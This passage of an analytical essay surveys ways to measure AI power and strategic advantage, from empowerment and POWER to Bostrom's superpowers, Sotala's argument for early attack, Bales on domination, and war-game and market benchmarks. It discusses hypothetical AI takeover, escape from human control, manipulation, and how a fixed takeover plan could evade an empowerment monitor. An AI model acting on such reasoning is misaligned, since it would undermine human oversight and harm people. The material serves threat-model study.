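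The original POWER measure also assumes perfect skill. Some course of action would lead a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say the person has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which replaces the best possible course of action with the best one the agent knows. Their example has five final states, and it is almost impossible to discover how to reach two of them. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent in the same situation has different power depending on its skill: 0.50 if it acts at random, 0.75 if it has learned to reach three of the states, and 0.83 if it knows how to reach all five.

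### Estimates for real AI agents

Exact calculation is practical only in small, fully specified worlds. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) found that the usual method required too much computation to run on a robot while it was operating. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead estimate "effective empowerment" from records of what an agent did. They train a neural network to predict future states with and without knowledge of the agent's action, and measure how much that knowledge improves the predictions. Because they use the agent's actual behaviour rather than the best possible behaviour, their measure reflects the agent's skill as well as its situation.

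Effective empowerment fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in a text version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle when Song and colleagues stopped asking the agent to reason step by step. On simulated websites, it correlated strongly with task performance in three of four areas. They also removed automatic login from one site and hid the password on another page. GPT-4o found the password and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, and its effective empowerment was higher when it typed valid login details than when it typed invalid ones. A monitor could use such a rise to detect that an agent had gained access, without a list of every kind of access.

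Other results were misleading. One model did badly on its tasks but scored well on empowerment because it went to real websites in 40% of its runs. On a customer-service test where all the models nearly always failed, the smallest model scored highest because it invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages. The measure also requires variety in behaviour. An agent that always took the same action in a given state would score zero, even if it achieved all its goals, because knowing its action would add nothing to a prediction. A system with one fixed plan for taking control could therefore score very low. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment also doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions.

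### Which measures credit Systems A and B

| Measure | Credits skill | Credits situation | Can anyone compute it for a real system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Yes | No | Only roughly, from a sample of simulated environments |
| Optimization power | Yes | Yes | Seldom, because it needs the system's preferences and a count of possible outcomes |
| Empowerment | No | Yes | Exactly only in small simulated worlds |
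| POWER | No | Yes | Exactly only in small simulated worlds |
| POWER with the agent's actual skill | Yes | Yes | Not without knowing how it would pursue many different goals |
| Effective empowerment | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an estimate from recorded behaviour |

System A, which has perfect exam results but no tools, would probably have much higher universal intelligence than System B, which runs payments, logistics and factories with moderate skill. Connecting A to a network would not change A's universal intelligence score. If A answers 100 four-choice questions correctly, it exerts 200 bits of optimization power but affects only the answer sheet.

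A's empowerment depends on what counts as an outcome. If the text on its screen counts, A has about 16,600 bits when it writes a 1,000-word answer, choosing each word freely from a vocabulary of 100,000, compared with 1,000 bits for B when it sends each of 1,000 lorries to one of two depots. If only events outside the computer count, A has no empowerment when nobody acts on its answers, and 1 bit when its advice can affect only whether a reader approves or rejects a loan.

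Empowerment and the original POWER measure overstate B's power. Some sequence of the millions of commands B could send may permanently lock out its operators, and both measures assume B could find it. The version of POWER that uses an agent's actual skill avoids this mistake and comes closest to what the claim that AI could overpower humanity requires. But it treats other people as part of a fixed environment. If B's operators cancel any unusual order within an hour, B may have a great deal of power over the next ten minutes and hardly any over next week. Calculating either figure requires knowing in advance how the operators would respond, including to tactics they had never seen.

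## Strategic advantage: power compared with rivals

Some writers prefer to measure an AI system's strategic advantage, meaning its power relative to that of its rivals, because rivals learn, arm themselves and form alliances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The technology would work just as well now, but everyone else has caught up.

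### Decisive and major strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI system has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. Bostrom also lists six skills that would help a system reach that position, which he calls superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the book, summarises them:

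- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategising: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning support and escaping human control.
- Hacking: stealing computers, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research: developing weapons, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity: earning money to pay for a takeover.

A system has one of these superpowers only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A program that hacks better than any human expert would not qualify if the world's security teams, using their own AI tools, could together keep it out.

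Later writers have tried to define "decisive" more precisely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the leader be able to keep its position indefinitely, and calls the technical possibility of such an advantage deeply uncertain. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post, proposes testing whether the leader could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and whether it would plausibly be willing to. The main obstacle is nuclear retaliation. The leader would have to disable its rivals' weapons, remove the people who could order their use, protect its own population, or not care about the damage.

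History supports the condition about willingness. For some years after the Second World War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several American hawks proposed a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise. In an argument about AI, however, it is better to leave willingness out of the measure, because whether AI systems would have reason to overpower people is already a separate premise. Including motive in the definition of capability would hide the need to defend that premise.

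An AI system also doesn't need to dominate the world to cause a catastrophe. For example, it could destroy both humanity and itself. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala therefore defines a weaker condition. A system has a major strategic advantage if its advantages are sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning serious damage to human well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths.

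A system could gain a strategic advantage over its rivals with a few "crucial capabilities" while being mediocre at everything else. Sotala focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How skilled a system must be to be dangerous depends on the defences it faces, so a system that would be a catastrophic risk in one decade could be manageable in the next. It also depends on what the system controls. Sotala notes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a great power's nuclear arsenal.

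Rivals can also give a hostile AI reason to act before it is sure of winning. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that a competing AI will take over in the meantime. Waiting gives it only a 6% chance overall, so it does better by acting now. Sotala argues that systems in this position might attack even though they expected to fail, and could do catastrophic damage before people contained them. If so, the lack of a decisive strategic advantage is less reassuring when there are several advanced systems than when there is only one.

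### Agents that outdo the best human groups

In February 2025, an online post, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, argued that milestones such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" do not pick out the capabilities that would bring humanity to a point of no return. It proposed watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI systems that can outdo even the most capable human organisations when both pursue strategies in the real world. At present, the post's author thinks, such action requires at least three kinds of skill:

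- modelling and predicting the world, especially individual people and groups;
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions;
- planning and acquiring resources over years, and changing the plans as circumstances change.

These are the skills of the best chief executives, generals and statesmen. An agent could have them without being good at everything. For example, an agent that was bad at solving Rubik's Cubes could pay or persuade someone else to solve one.

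The author claims that AI agents will pose no existential risk until they match humans at strategy, and will probably pose one soon after. Humanity would then be safe only if the agents had goals compatible with human interests, or if people could accurately judge and limit their capabilities. The claim about timing is plausible for an agent that has to outmanoeuvre governments for years, but less so for a system that only has to design a disease, which requires little coalition-building. Sotala's crucial capabilities include several such shortcuts.

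A commenter objected that the standard would rise as people gained AI advisers and the best human groups became better at strategy. An agent that would have been superhuman in 2025 might not be in 2030, and AI might become arbitrarily powerful without ever counting as superhuman. The author replied that human strategic ability has always changed, as it did when someone invented crowdfunding, and accepted that people might in principle stay ahead of AI this way. But the author did not think this was the best hope, because an AI agent could copy most of the strategies and tools that made people stronger. The exceptions would be improvements to people themselves, such as brain implants.

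A measure of relative power should use a standard that rises as people's own AI improves, since an agent that people can reliably defeat with their AI has not overpowered anyone. But this makes the measure harder to use, because an evaluator would have to test the agent against the best human groups equipped with the best AI, and repeat the test whenever those tools improved.

Another commenter imagined a strategically gifted agent running on a laptop with little money, and doubted that humanity would have lost anything. The author replied that the definition concerns what an agent can do in its actual situation, so an agent without the resources to act does not qualify. By this standard, System A, which excels in examinations but has no tools, is not strategically superhuman while nobody acts on its answers. It might become so without being connected to anything, if people came to follow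 its advice. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee dares to go against it.

### What people would lose

AI can gain power without reducing anyone else's. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do many things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. When a researcher cures cancer, the researcher gains money and influence and patients gain health, so they all gain power-to. Power-over is always held over someone, although that person may have agreed to it, as basketball players do when they accept their coach's decisions.

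An argument that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it needs a further reason to think that the systems would use their power against people or acquire it at people's expense. Arguments that AI will seek power are about power-to, the ability to achieve goals, because money and technology help with almost any goal. The claim that one party's gain in power is another's loss is true of a different kind of power, illegitimate power-over.

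Bales distinguishes three results for humans:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, for instance by forcing them to work.
- Incapacitation: people lose the power to build good lives, because they can't get food or shelter, say, or form social ties.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

If AI systems took over the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth to people, humanity would be largely disenfranchised, but people could still live well and run their own affairs.

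An AI system might dominate people to use their labour or to stop them switching it off. Either motive applies only if the system is in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Force also has to serve the system's goals better than trade. Countries often find it cheaper to buy from their neighbours than to invade them, and an AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation from humans using other AI systems.

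The route through resources does not depend on that zone, because an AI system could take land, energy and factories that people need even if its goals required nothing from the people themselves. Whether it would do so depends largely on how broad those goals are. A stock-trading system that only has to give advice within the next minute needs few resources, whereas one that has to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, could always use more of them.

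Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful. He finds the case for human disempowerment relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than people, have wide-ranging goals and pursue power without limit. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and leaves the question unsettled.

His distinction also limits what we can conclude from a relative measure. Suppose humanity's strength doubles from 10 to 20 while that of AI systems grows from 1 to 100. People can do more than before, but they have gone from being ten times stronger than AI systems to five times weaker. AI systems may now be *able* to dominate people, which matters a great deal for safety, but the change in relative strength is not evidence that anyone has lost anything.

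### How much a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on the kind of contest. Suppose two sides have strengths A and B, and the first side's chance of winning is

A^m / (A^m + B^m),

where the exponent m reflects how decisive the contest is. When m = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which strength buys tickets. As m rises it becomes more like an auction, where the higher bid always wins.

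| First side's strength relative to the second | Chance of winning, m = 1 | Chance of winning, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 52% | 59% |
| 2 times | 67% | 94% |
| 10 times | 91% | 99.99% |

To have a 99% chance of winning, a side needs to be 99 times as strong as its rival when m = 1, but only about 3.2 times as strong when m = 4. The value of m matters even more for a plan with many steps. If a takeover required winning ten separate contests, a system twice as strong as its rival would succeed about 2% of the time when m = 1 and 55% when m = 4.

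Rivals can cancel a leader's advantage by forming an alliance. If three rivals, each half as strong as the leader, could add their strengths together, the leader's chance of winning at m = 4 would fall from 94% to 16%. A system can therefore be stronger than any single government or company and still lose to them as a group, which is why Bostrom defines his superpowers relative to the whole of civilisation.

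The same arithmetic helps with a dispute about how long a lead must be to be decisive. In *Situational Awareness*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of only months could be enough if AI rapidly improves itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that very advanced AI might overwhelm rivals who have today's systems but not rivals only slightly behind. If strength doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader only 1.4 times as strong as its rival, with a 59% chance of winning at m = 1 and 80% at m = 4. If strength doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as strong, and it wins over 98% of the time even at m = 1.

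Whether growth would continue at such a rate is disputed. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines Bostrom's model, in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant while a more intelligent system puts in more effort, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth approaches a straight line, and a six-month lead becomes a smaller relative advantage over time. For example, if two rivals start six months apart and each gain one unit a year, they stand at 1 and 0.5 after the leader's first year, but at 5 and 4.5 after its fifth. Benthall also points out that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, so nobody can check which case applies.

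Rivals may act before they know whether AGI would give one country an overwhelming advantage, so the expectation of that advantage is dangerous even if it is wrong. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that countries afraid of falling behind might turn to sabotage or even missile strikes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that a race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself a serious security risk for the United States.

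### When power has to be bought

The contest formula takes each side's strength as given. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) asks how an AI would acquire that strength. He starts from a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything from any weaker one. This is the contest formula with m so high that the stronger side always wins. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than every human and always wants more resources takes everything.

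In Gans's model, however, the AI begins with no power and has to spend resources to gain it. It keeps gaining strength as long as the next step brings in more resources than it uses. Suppose human strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and people hold 100 units of resources in total, also spread evenly. An AI of strength y can take 100y units. If reaching that strength uses 50y² units, each step up to y = 1 brings in more than it uses, so the AI takes all 100 units and has 50 left. If reaching it uses twice as much, 100y², the AI stops at y = 0.5, takes 50 units and has 25 left. The stronger half of humanity then loses nothing, although the AI's goal is the same in both cases.

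The AI also needs enough resources from the targets it has already taken to take the next one. If even the weakest target required some resources to take, an AI with none, like System A, could never begin unless somebody gave it resources or traded with it. In this model, restricting what an AI can own or earn early on may matter more than its skill.

Gans argues that if an AI can improve its ability to seize resources only by building a separate, specialised AI, it faces the same problem as its makers. The new system would be stronger than its creator and could take the creator's resources too. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would therefore refuse to build it. Gans acknowledges that this argument fails if an AI can increase its own power while keeping its original goals, or can control the AI it builds better than people can control AI.

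The jungle model leaves out the resources used up in fighting and the ability of weaker agents to form coalitions, which both matter in real conflicts. These omissions favour the strongest agent, so the model describes an extreme case and is a poor guide to how likely a takeover is.

### Testing strategic advantage beforehand

Researchers can't observe a struggle for world domination in advance, so they study smaller contests. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne ran war games in which three AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose what to announce and what to actually do, with options ranging from surrender to nuclear war. There were 21 games, three of them between copies of the same model.

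Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games and GPT-5.2 lost all four. With a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. GPT-5.2 had usually shown restraint, and opponents that predicted more of the same were unprepared when it escalated near the end. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, as Payne notes, so time pressure may not explain the whole reversal.

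If this reversal is real, no single number for each model's strength could predict who wins. The overall results may show the same problem. Claude and Gemini 3 Flash each split their six games with GPT-5.2, which suggests they are equally strong, yet Claude beat Gemini in five of six games. This is weak evidence, since a player would win at least five of six games against an equal opponent about 11% of the time.

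The results of war games also depend on their design. Payne's models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. By contrast, the six models in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. Their choices resembled those of humans in the first rounds of four crisis simulations and then diverged. But resemblance to human players does not measure advantage, because a system that overpowered people would presumably do something they had not thought of.

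One advantage of testing negotiation is that researchers can use real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, closing deals without checking with them first. In two of the four runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents on average sold for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less than Haiku agents, in a market where the average price was about $20. Prices also depended on the opponent. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 from Opus buyers.

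People with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed their disadvantage. They rated their deals 4.06 on average, on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. Arguments about gradual loss of power depend on something like this, since people who don't know they are losing have no reason to resist. But these participants were colleagues trading household items, and Anthropic did not try to make the market very adversarial. A government negotiating over its electricity supply would check the terms more carefully.

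In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents act as the farmers, roasters and retailers in a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days, each trying to earn as much as it can. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. Each agent's income depends on its bargains with the others, so the test comes closer to measuring strategic advantage than one in which an agent works alone.

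*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested a different skill, keeping a company solvent for years. Eleven models managed a company's finances for 132 simulated months, and only 16% of runs survived to the end. Larger models did not reliably do better. The test dates from March, but *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) still found in September that agents were not consistently reliable across business tasks, from answering questions to making decisions over time. These results are evidence against the tested models having the planning skill that *Not all capabilities will be created equal* requires.

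According to *Business Arena* (2026), real markets have hidden information, changing conditions and no single correct course of action, while simpler simulations are easier to score but leave out much of what makes business hard. Simulations also limit who can act and what they can do, whereas a real rival could call the police, buy the company or cut off the electricity.

War games and markets between AI agents also leave out the opponent that matters most for the risk argument, a capable group of people with their own AI tools. An evaluator could put such a group against an AI agent and vary the resources each side starts with. If the agent won half the time with a tenth of the group's money, its strategic skill would have made up for a tenfold disadvantage, which the evaluator could compare with the resources the agent actually has. The result would apply only to that game and to the tools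 the group had at the time.

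## The argument that task skill brings power

Evaluators can measure an AI system's task skill before release, but they can test its strategic advantage only in small games. People who argue that AI is dangerous therefore usually infer power from skill. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will exceed people at most cognitive tasks.
2. Some cognitive tasks, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion, bring great power to whoever does them very well.
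3. Therefore AI systems could gain great power.

The conclusion does not quite follow. If AI outperformed people at 95 of 100 tasks and the other five were the ones that bring power, both premises would be true and AI might still have little power. This could happen, because training works best on tasks with checkable answers, and political strategy is not one of them. The word "whoever" is also unclear, because it could mean the AI or its owner. When a company's AI designs a profitable drug, the company gets the money.

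### Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, deals with the first problem through his definition of "advanced capability". An AI system has it if the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Several smaller systems working together can count as a single system.

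With this definition, evaluators can ignore tasks that are irrelevant to power. A system that cannot transcribe music still qualifies if it is better than any human at hacking and strategy. Carlsmith also does not have to decide when AI reaches "human level", a phrase that people use in several senses, or how fast the economy would have to grow.

However, a benchmark score alone doesn't show whether a system qualifies. Someone first has to establish which tasks bring power, so the hard part of premise 2 becomes part of premise 1. Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise and that which tasks bring power can change dramatically as society changes. Hacking skill, for example, would bring much less power if every bank and utility had equally good AI defending it.

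Carlsmith's standard is also fairly low. His system only has to outperform the best humans, whereas Bostrom's superpowers require a system to exceed the rest of civilisation. Carlsmith thinks his condition is closer to necessary for danger than sufficient, and he doubts that any threshold is both. His argument therefore depends on later premises, including that some systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage, and that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.

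In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people would be able to build systems with advanced capability, planning and an understanding of power. He put the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by then at only about 5%, and raised this to over 10% a year later. The difference between 65% and 5% also reflects doubts about motives and safeguards, so we cannot infer from it how weak he considers the link between skill and power.

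System A, which beats every expert in examinations but has no tools, might have advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense if its skill extended to research and strategy. His definition therefore covers the kinds of task skill that matter most, but not the affordances, such as tools, that a system needs to use those skills.

### Whether people share in AI's power

Narayanan and Kapoor object in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people with AI tools might do the important tasks as well as AI systems do. They argue that the important thing to measure is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. In their view, people gained this power through tools rather than better brains, and AI is one more tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

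In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of an AI agent that makes art. It would be much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator.

She expects AI agents to have a larger advantage where situations change quickly, and she expects people with AI tools to do most large, one-off tasks, such as advanced science. Suppose an AI takes one minute over each decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it. A plan with 100 decisions then takes 100 minutes without checks and 1,100 minutes with them. The extra time, roughly 17 hours, would hardly matter in a year-long research project but could decide the outcome of a cyberattack. Checking less would save time but give people less control over what the AI did.

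The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, argues that comparisons of intelligence can be meaningful. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares intelligence to size. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, even though size has many dimensions. The paper borrows a joke argument that denies this, claiming that no machine can be larger than a human because a person standing on a train is larger than either alone. Similarly, an AI could be so much more intelligent than people that the difficulty of defining intelligence would stop mattering.

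This answers the claim about words well, but it does not establish who would be in control. A jumbo jet is far larger than its pilot, but the pilot still steers it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI through audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can access. The AI Futures Project accepts that such methods could work while AI is close to human level, but compares using them against a hostile superintelligence to relying on good passwords against a national intelligence agency.

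### Authority and trust

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the skills AI companies are training bring much power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) considers the two senses of "intelligence" that Vinding separated. If it means the ability to achieve goals, Patel says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract concepts, he says, the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

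Patel argues that power in the real world comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you than from strategic reasoning. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people see the government that gives him authority as legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about power because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. He concludes that making AI very good at tasks like coding is not strongly correlated with making it powerful.

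Some readers replied that comparisons among humans are misleading. One commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Another pointed out that differences in intelligence among people are small compared with the gap that might separate people from a superintelligence.

A weak correlation between skill and influence among people does not rule out a large effect from a large gap in skill. Suppose a person's influence is the sum of their skill and their authority, which are independent and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 2 points for skill and 10 for authority. The correlation between skill and influence is then only about 0.2. Yet an AI with average authority and skill 30 points above average would have more influence than 99.8% of people. A lack of authority could cancel this effect. If the AI's authority were 30 points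 below average, because nobody trusted it and it had no legal rights, it would have only average influence.

Grace disputes that people are nearly identical in ability. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 Elo points, while the gap between amateur play and random moves may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. This is evidence that human skill at a game can vary widely, but it doesn't show how much political influence superhuman skill would bring.

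Patel's objection also applies only to the way companies train AI now. He accepts that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives. A commenter on the copy of his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined an AI with a great physicist's understanding of technology and a successful politician's understanding of people. Few humans have both, and the combination could be more useful than either alone, since a politician may not see what a new technology makes possible and a physicist may not know how to get anyone to build it.

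AI can also win trust in an unusual way, by talking to everyone. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site compared this to an election in which only one candidate could speak to every voter individually. Another replied that AI's reach grows faster than accountability for its actions, since people still need to know whether a particular person approved what an AI agent did. Employers and officials may refuse to rely on an agent without knowing this, even if it is pleasant to talk to.

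People might also hand over authority to AI without being persuaded to, because it is useful. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. These figures show that people consult AI, but not that they have given up authority. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe. Better evidence would show how often people overrule the advice and whether they could still do the job without it.

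### Smarter groups and many copies

Patel concedes that intelligence matters a lot for groups. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he says a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Intelligence benefits other people too, because smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise complicated projects. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

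The national figures are weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because wealth may raise test scores by paying for better schools and nutrition. The concession still matters because a developer can run thousands of copies of one AI system. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argued that a single AI is already a group, since it can copy itself and share memories, and that AI systems can communicate with one another more easily than with people.

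Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. Another reader thought these were much the same, since Amazon outcompetes other shops partly by thinking hard, as an organisation, about its supply chain and what to stock. The two pictures differ mainly in how AI would gain power, and how soon. A firm has to win customers and obey the law, which gives other people time to respond.

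Ownership also affects who holds the power. If the firm's shareholders can replace its AI managers, its success makes the shareholders powerful. But if the shareholders cannot tell what the managers are doing, or would be ruined by switching them off, the AI holds much of that power in practice.

Grace argues that the case for catastrophe proves too much, because it would also apply to existing corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power and can do things far beyond any individual's ability. They cause real problems, but few people think they will destroy the world. If this is because corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, then the argument about AI needs to mention this difference. Carlsmith does mention it, noting that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a corporation with no people in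 it. An automated firm of the kind Patel predicts would lose some of those restraints as it replaced its staff.

### Intelligence and other advantages

Grace also questions whether greater intelligence would outweigh money, allies, social standing and legal rights. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. By her rough figures, a person with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, an advantage that is unlikely to let them dominate others. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the popular comparison in which humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

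Grace, too, traces human success to shared and accumulated knowledge. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. She infers that an AI only as intelligent as one human would not outdo a whole society.

The Manhattan Project, for instance, took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. If it took three years, that is 300,000 person-years of work. One AI system that worked twice as fast as an average participant would need 150,000 years to do it. A million such systems could do it in about eight weeks if all of the work were thinking. But much of it was building factories and refining uranium, which extra thinking would speed up far less.

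This is why Grace says the amount of AI labour matters as well as the intelligence of each system. If all AI systems together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world, but if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations, they probably could. The amount of labour they devoted to their own aims would also matter, since most of their labour might go to work people had given them.

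Tasks where success depends on the best individual are an exception. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but none can solve a problem of difficulty 10. Adding more mathematicians of the same ability may not help, so the first AI to solve a problem of difficulty 10 has overtaken both the best mathematician and human society as a whole. The number of AI systems needed to seize power depends partly on whether seizing power is more like that problem or more like the Manhattan Project.

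AI systems could also overtake people gradually, if their intelligence helped them accumulate resources faster. Suppose AI systems start with one-thousandth of the resources people have, and the systems' resources grow by 30% a year while people's grow by 3%. The systems would catch up in about 30 years. But if their owners took nine-tenths of the gains, the systems' resources would also grow by only 3% a year and they would never catch up. Grace considers it plausible that something like the second case would hold at first, because people would own the systems and might not pay them wages.

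Some of the points she raises favour AI over humans. She guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, the abilities she thinks made humans successful. She also sees a constant risk that AI systems would talk people into giving them power. She concludes that catastrophe is a reasonable concern but sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

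### Limits outside the system

Even very strong AI might gain power slowly if other parts of society had to change first. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a long causal chain between an improvement in AI and its effects on society. Someone has to turn the new ability into a product, and companies have to adopt it and reorganise their work. People can shape or stop the process at each step. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so an AI could not remove them just by improving its own design. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability from power to argue that AI development has no critical point of the kind many people fear.

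In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November essay announcing a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they hold that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

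Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. The researchers want to find out whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient, and they think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform.

They only partly accept premise 1, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Their point about institutions would still hold if that gap closed.

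Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic, agree that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason for those bottlenecks to be close to the human range, and they point out that human intelligence took people to the Moon despite its many limitations.

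This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks the best humans have reached a natural ceiling. It also doesn't require AI to be all-powerful. The blog post *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, since even a system with unlimited memory and computing power would have to obey physics. But the reply is weaker against Kapoor and colleagues, because the bottlenecks they describe are mostly delays. For example, a drug trial that follows patients for five years would take that long even if a superintelligence had designed the drug.

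A better reply, from the AI Futures Project, is that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that the ones who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. A superintelligent system could then help overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a system cannot change a licensing rule by rewriting its own code, but it might be able to persuade the people who make the rule to change it.

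Institutions also delay some dangers much less than they delay benefits. A new medicine has to pass trials before it can be sold, but someone who designs a disease can release it without approval. The bottleneck position gives people reason to expect more time if a takeover happens gradually, through ordinary business and politics. Society would need other defences against an attack that avoided those institutions, which is one reason Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on making society more resilient is compatible with taking such attacks seriously.

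### The facts in dispute

The two sides agree on a good deal about the near future. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a statement with several co-authors, says that until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, if it does, AI will mostly behave like a normal tool. It also says that high benchmark scores do not mean AI can automate the corresponding work. The remaining disagreement depends on several empirical claims:

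- **Transfer.** Skill at checkable tasks may or may not carry over to strategy and persuasion. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said it would count against his view if AI generalised well from games to more open-ended tasks, or if people could build truly convincing simulations.
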